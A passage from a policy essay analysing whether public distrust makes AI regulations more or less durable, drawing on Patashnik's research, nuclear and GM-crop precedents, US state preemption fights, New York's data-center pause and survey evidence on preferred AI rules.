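Residents who call payments bribes have a valid complaint about power as well as money. NorthPoint wrote the terms of its offer and made the cheques conditional on approval. Ed Negra, another neighbour of the Hazle site, said that developers "can't just throw their money around and think they can go" wherever they like. A national dividend could have the same weakness. If the public fund held non-voting shares, everyone would get a little richer, but the same few executives would still decide what to build. Voting shares would give the public some control, though the politicians running the fund would exercise it.

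The objection that compensation is a bribe can go too far. A court might order payment for a neighbour's lower property value anyway, and a poor family may need $10,000 more than a seat at a planning meeting. The offer looks least like a bribe when residents help set the terms and can still refuse afterwards.

The opposite criticism is that redistribution is the wrong place to start. An essay in City Journal argues for "diffusionism", or putting AI's capabilities into as many hands as possible before arguing over how to divide the returns. It cites a study in which an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 14% more issues an hour overall, and helped the least skilled resolve 34% more. The essay argues that people who experience gains like these would have their own reasons to support AI.

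They back this with polling by Echelon Insights, which divided American voters into seven "tribes". Two that already like AI make up 30% of voters. Adding a third, which is lukewarm about AI but keen on technology in general, would bring the total to 42%. To reach a majority, the coalition would also need just under half of the "Passive Youth", a sceptical group that makes up 18% of voters.

The evidence on whether using AI makes people like it is mixed. In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, people encouraged to use ChatGPT thought better of AI. But Americans overall have not become less concerned as chatbot use has spread, and those under 30 have become more worried. The productivity studies can also support a more pessimistic interpretation. If AI helps a novice almost match an expert, employers have less reason to pay for expertise, so the gain may go to them even though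 everyone has the tool.

The Tony Blair Institute wants governments to start with small, visible improvements to public services that people use often, and to avoid overselling what AI can do. Unlike handing out chatbots, this can benefit people who never use AI themselves, such as a patient who gets an appointment sooner. But people living near a data center would still have to put up with the noise. The City Journal article acknowledges this and says that supporters must make the case for data centers through "tangible local benefit", which means returning to the bargaining it had favoured postponing.

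## Does public distrust make AI rules more or less durable?

The benefits a town negotiates can disappear when a new council or Congress changes the rules. A durable rule survives changes of government, lobbying and shifts in opinion, and remains effective. Distrust of AI has helped American states keep the power to write AI laws, but it hasn't protected every law they wrote. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker version, although majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

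### What keeps a rule in place

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik followed American reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airlines to see which survived. In 1978 Congress let airlines set their own fares and routes, and it later abolished the agency that used to set them. New airlines and their passengers came to depend on the change, and no agency was left to run the old system. In 1986 Congress closed many tax loopholes in exchange for lower rates. Taxpayers in general gained, but few lobbied to keep the loopholes closed, and Congress later opened new ones.

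Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that a policy tends to last when it creates groups with a stake in it, leads companies to make investments they can't easily reverse, and weakens or divides its opponents. He considers a policy at risk when its benefits are spread thinly and its costs fall heavily on a few. He also thinks polls taken when a law passes are a poor guide to its future, because organised groups pay attention for much longer than voters do.

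He also cited research showing that federal programs had a 4–5% chance of ending or changing substantially in each of their first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths would do so within a decade. He mentioned other research that found Congress is more likely to repeal a law passed by one party than a law passed with the same number of votes from both.

AI safety rules have several of these weaknesses. If an audit prevents a disaster, nobody can point to the people it saved, but the company that paid for the audit knows what it cost. SoRelle (2025), reviewing Patashnik's later book *Countermobilization*, explains that people who lose from a policy need motives, means and opportunities to fight back. AI companies have all three, since they can afford lobbyists and can take their case to Congress, federal agencies, the courts or any of 50 state legislatures. SoRelle would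 prefer to reserve "backlash" for people who fear losing status, which would exclude much of this lobbying, but the lobbying can still undo a rule.

Public demand for regulation may also fall once the government acts. The political scientists Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien compare the public to a thermostat, which calls for less heat as the room warms up. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) describes their finding that people favour more spending when spending declines and less when it increases. Applied to AI, the idea is:

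demand for more regulation = regulation people want − regulation they think they have

Suppose voters want AI regulation at level 7 on a ten-point scale and think they have level 2. Their demand for more regulation is the difference, 5. If Congress then raises regulation to 6, demand falls to 1, even though voters still want level 7. They would favour loosening the rules only if Congress went past 7. When demand falls after a law passes, the law has fewer people campaigning for it, but that doesn't mean people regret it.

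Most of the evidence for this pattern concerns spending, though the Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Thermostatic Response* finds it in climate opinion too. Americans' concern about climate change began to fall steeply around Barack Obama's election in 2008, so people may respond to what they expect a government to do as well as to what it has done. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* argues that opinion on nonpartisan issues doesn't respond to a change of party in power, because people expect the same policy from either party. Soroka (2017) adds that people can respond only if they get clear information about policy, and that such information is harder to get when national and state governments share responsibility.

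AI was close to a nonpartisan issue in 2024, but Democrats and Republicans have since diverged in how much they trust AI companies. If that continues and a Democratic president passes strict AI rules, Republicans may be the first to decide that the country has enough of them. For now, American AI rules are scattered among the states, so many voters may not notice them, which could keep demand for regulation high.

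In *How long do policy changes matter*, economist Zach Groff reaches a more hopeful estimate of how long policies last by comparing state policies that narrowly passed in a referendum with ones that narrowly failed. When the vote is within 2.5 points of the threshold, luck largely decides which side wins, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that failed.

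Groff found no evidence that policies built their own support, although Patashnik's theory would predict that they do. He thinks they lasted because people stopped paying attention to them. Policies that attracted more interest after the vote or directly affected more people were somewhat less durable. If Groff is right, continuing anger about AI could make a rule less secure by giving politicians a reason to keep reopening it. But most of his evidence comes from referendums in which voters said yes or no to a single measure. A complicated law that companies can weaken one clause at a time probably needs organised defenders more than a simple ban does.

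### How distrust could help or hurt

People who think distrust will strengthen AI rules usually emphasise that it is widely shared. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues that doubts about new technologies cross party lines, and that politicians usually respond to public alarm with oversight. Broad distrust could also help a law win votes from both parties, which would make repeal less likely. Even City Journal, which wants AI to spread, told the White House in March 2026 that it had lost the fight to control AI policy from Washington, at least for now.

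Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is more worried about the kind of rules distrust will produce. He agrees that the federal government can't go on regulating AI as little as it does, but thinks a "draconian pause" is equally unsustainable. The longer Congress waits, he argues, the more likely it is to rush through a law after a crisis that fails to protect Americans and damages the industry. The Tony Blair Institute makes a similar argument about moratoriums on data centers.

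Distrust of the government could push voters towards bans. Audits work only if inspectors are competent and honest, and most Americans have little confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Someone who trusts neither the company nor the inspector can reasonably prefer a ban on data centers, because anyone can see whether one has been built. But a ban hurts more people and companies than an audit does, and gives them more reason to fight it.

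Opinion can also change faster than law. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found significant changes in people's acceptance of AI between 2022 and 2023, while the EU took from 2021 to 2024 to finish its AI Act. The study therefore recommends rules that governments can adapt as opinion and technology change. This would help keep the rules relevant, but it would also make them easier for lobbyists to weaken. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which had not yet taken effect.

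### What nuclear power and GM crops left behind

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. By the early 1970s critics, including some of its own engineers, accused it of neglecting safety to help the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and moved safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency.

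Distrust wasn't the only reason for the split. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon wanted a separate regulator partly because he expected it to license plants faster. People who wanted safer plants and people who wanted more of them could therefore support the same change, which, in Patashnik's terms, divided the potential opposition.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has lasted more than 50 years, well past the peak of public fear. About six in ten Americans favour building more nuclear plants. In 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress told the NRC to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Public distrust helped create an independent regulator but couldn't guarantee how strict it would remain.

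The United States has given one AI agency roughly the two jobs that Congress had separated for nuclear power. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center tests AI models for dangers and is also supposed to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

Europe's distrust of GM food led to rules that have also lasted. The EU's informal moratorium on new approvals ended in 2004, but by then EU law required companies to get GM food approved, trace it through the supply chain and label it. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization and largely won in 2006, yet the approval and labelling rules stayed. Since 2015, each EU country has also been able to ban the growing of GM crops, and most have done so in all or part of their territory.

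The rules survived partly because they spared European livestock farmers, who could have fought them. These farmers feed their animals large amounts of cheap imported GM soya, and shops don't have to label the resulting meat, milk and eggs. Organic growers and supermarkets also built businesses on avoiding GM ingredients, and many of the companies that lost out were American.

That balance changed with gene editing, which can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules. European plant breeders and scientists objected, and in December 2025 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to exempt many of these plants from most of the requirements. The old rules still cover plants that contain genes from unrelated species. As with nuclear power, the rules outlasted the panic,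 and opponents succeeded in loosening them after gaining strong domestic allies.

Austria's ban on nuclear power shows that a blunt ban can last too. Parliament passed it unanimously weeks after the 1978 referendum on Zwentendorf, and it is still in force. But no Austrian reactor had ever opened, so there was no working industry to fight for repeal. Anyone banning AI would face companies with enormous investments and millions of people who already use it.

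### The fight over state AI laws

Distrust of AI has most clearly affected attempts at federal preemption, which would replace or override state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces these attempts since December 2025. The table adds an earlier Senate vote and a draft bill described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

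| Date | What happened | Effect on state AI laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | The Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill | States kept their powers |
| December 2025 | Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and cut states with "onerous" ones off from some broadband money | Lawsuits and financial pressure, but no automatic repeal |
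| March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | None unless Congress acts |
| June 2026 | Two members of Congress, one from each party, published a draft with national safety duties and a three-year limit on state laws | None, as it was only a draft |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law overrides conflicting rules such as Colorado's | Disputed; the statement was only a proposal |
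| July 2026 | The same two members introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act | None unless it passes |

The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the ban on enforcing state AI rules is weaker evidence that distrust protects those rules than the margin suggests. Opposition was broad, and Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. But senators had nearly agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, and when that deal collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted to remove it. Many opponents were also defending child safety, privacy or states' rights. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell spoke of robocalls and deepfakes, which people can oppose without thinking of AI as an elite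 project.

Public distrust of AI was not enough to preserve Colorado's 2024 law, which tried to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the law with one based mainly on notifying people, which the privacy group EPIC says removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Patashnik's theory would predict this, because the law lacked an organised group of supporters who knew they had something to lose, and voters' anger did not make up for that. Companies knew what the law would cost them, while someone whom a biased system turned down for a job might never find out that the law could have helped her.

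The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government power over the most advanced AI models, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, called for a "floor" instead, so that states could keep any law more protective than the federal one.

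A single national standard would give companies something they want, so they would have a reason to defend it. But if a later Congress weakened it, states couldn't fill the gap. A federal minimum would let states keep stricter rules as a backup, but it would give companies much less in return, so the bill might lose its Republican sponsors. If Democrats then passed it alone, it would be easier to repeal.

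Democrats disagree about how much to compromise on AI regulation. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between those working with Republicans and those who want sweeping regulation. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) describes a similar dispute in the Senate that September over how far a safety bill should go. Voters in both parties distrust AI, but their representatives haven't agreed on what to do about it.

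### New York's pause

On July 14, 2026, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the first statewide moratorium on large data centers. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that her executive order pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or some kinds of research, as well as projects whose applications were already complete. Developers who need only local permits can proceed.

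The order is weak protection because a governor can revoke it without the legislature. Hochul said the pause would last up to a year, but the order sets no end date. The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium, which would apply to data centers of 20 megawatts or more and create new electricity and water rates for large data centers. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* predicted that she would veto the bill by the end of the year.

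The legislature's bill and Hochul's order would also attract different supporters. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* reports that the bill includes labor protections, which could give some unions a reason to defend it. The president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union immediately attacked Hochul's order, saying a moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs", according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The campaign group Food & Water Watch wanted a pause of nearly three years.

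New York was also a fairly easy place to start. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of data centers running at the end of 2025, while Virginia had 11,275, about 17 times as much. Fewer New York workers, landowners and local governments depend on the industry, so a pause has fewer opponents there. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which also elected opponents of data centers as governors, are major centers for the industry. Any pause in those states would therefore face much stronger resistance.

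A moratorium is temporary, so its lasting effect depends on what replaces it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) reports that state officials must publish proposals on connecting large electricity users by February 12, 2027, and that Hochul plans legislation on tax incentives and grid costs. A law that makes data centers pay for their own grid upgrades could outlast the pause, because households would have a clear reason to defend it. If the legislature can't agree on a law, the pause will have delayed some data centers without changing who pays for their grid upgrades.

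### A ban and a compact

Bernie Sanders wants to go much further than Hochul. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium on data centers until strong AI regulations are in place. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Reason described that November in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill, which hasn't become law, would outlaw AI that surpasses humans, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

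If Reason is right that the bill would cover AI people already use, millions of people would immediately lose something, and many of them would notice. A ban limited to AI systems that don't exist yet would take nothing away from ordinary users, though it would still threaten companies that have invested in building them. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress. That version would probably be easier to defend, as long as officials could define and detect what it prohibited.

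Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed an international agreement instead. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law.

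G20 declarations don't bind member countries, so a new government could abandon the compact without repealing anything. In February 2025 Britain itself joined the United States in refusing to sign an AI declaration at a summit in Paris. The compact would be harder to abandon if countries wrote it into their own laws and companies had already paid for the reporting systems it required.

### Which rules people would choose

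Burnham's approach is more popular in Britain than in the two countries that dominate AI. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, as in the earlier conjoint experiment on prices and jobs.

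People's strongest preference was for proposals that put safety ahead of innovation. They chose these about 56% of the time and the others about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. Their preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong.

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Governments or companies? | International or national? |
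| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| India | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |

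Neither political ideology nor trust in government was associated with support for regulation. This suggests AI rules could survive a change of party, and it weakens the argument that people who doubt their government will reject regulation. But the preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, so it could fade if AI seemed safer or jump after an accident, which Lundgren and Tallberg note has happened with nuclear power.

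Respondents also didn't have to choose between safety and a cheaper product, a new medicine or a construction job. Even the less popular proposals scored above the middle of the scale, so people seem to approve of almost any regulation when they don't have to give anything up for it.

### Is AI safety an elite project too?

People who campaign for AI safety often make a greater-good argument too. They ask the public to accept slower progress so that humanity can avoid a catastrophe, and they don't always say who would lose out. A patient waiting for a new drug or a pipefitter waiting for a construction job could feel sacrificed by these campaigners, much as a bookkeeper might feel sacrificed by the AI companies.

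AI safety also has rich backers. One of its largest funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Anthropic, which also backs AI rules, is trying to build the technology it warns about. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was scaring people into supporting rules that would hurt its smaller rivals. On the left, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the people racing to build superhuman AI and many of those warning against it share an ideology and some of the same wealthy patrons.

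Who funds a rule doesn't determine whether it is good, and the companies opposing strict rules have plenty of money too. But the criticism does point to a problem. Patashnik's research suggests that a safety rule will last longer if some powerful companies gain from it. Populists see such gains as evidence of corruption, so the support that would help a rule survive in Congress could make it look worse to voters.

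The main reply to the charge that putting safety first is only an elite concern is that safety rules are popular with both parties, as the Annenberg survey suggests. More directly, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, a lot of education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. If the charge were true, this elite should have favoured safety more strongly.

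However, the same elite was keener than other people to give authority to governments rather than companies. A populist could therefore accept that ordinary people want safe AI while objecting to the officials and experts who would decide what counts as safe.

Policies with popular goals have provoked backlash before. In 2018 the French government planned to raise fuel taxes, partly to cut carbon emissions. Many French people were worried about climate change, but drivers who depended on their cars put on yellow safety vests, blocked roads and accused President Emmanuel Macron of governing for the rich. He dropped the increase within weeks. An AI safety rule that raised the price of a tool people used every day could meet the same response, though most of the rules now before Congress would put the cost on developers, and users might never notice it.

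For now, populists more often support AI safety than oppose it. Sanders and Bannon both want to stop the development of more powerful AI, and neither depends on Silicon Valley donors. They are less likely to defend a system in which AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, even if safety researchers helped design it. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of losing populist support by having a public body assign the auditors and charge the companies for them.
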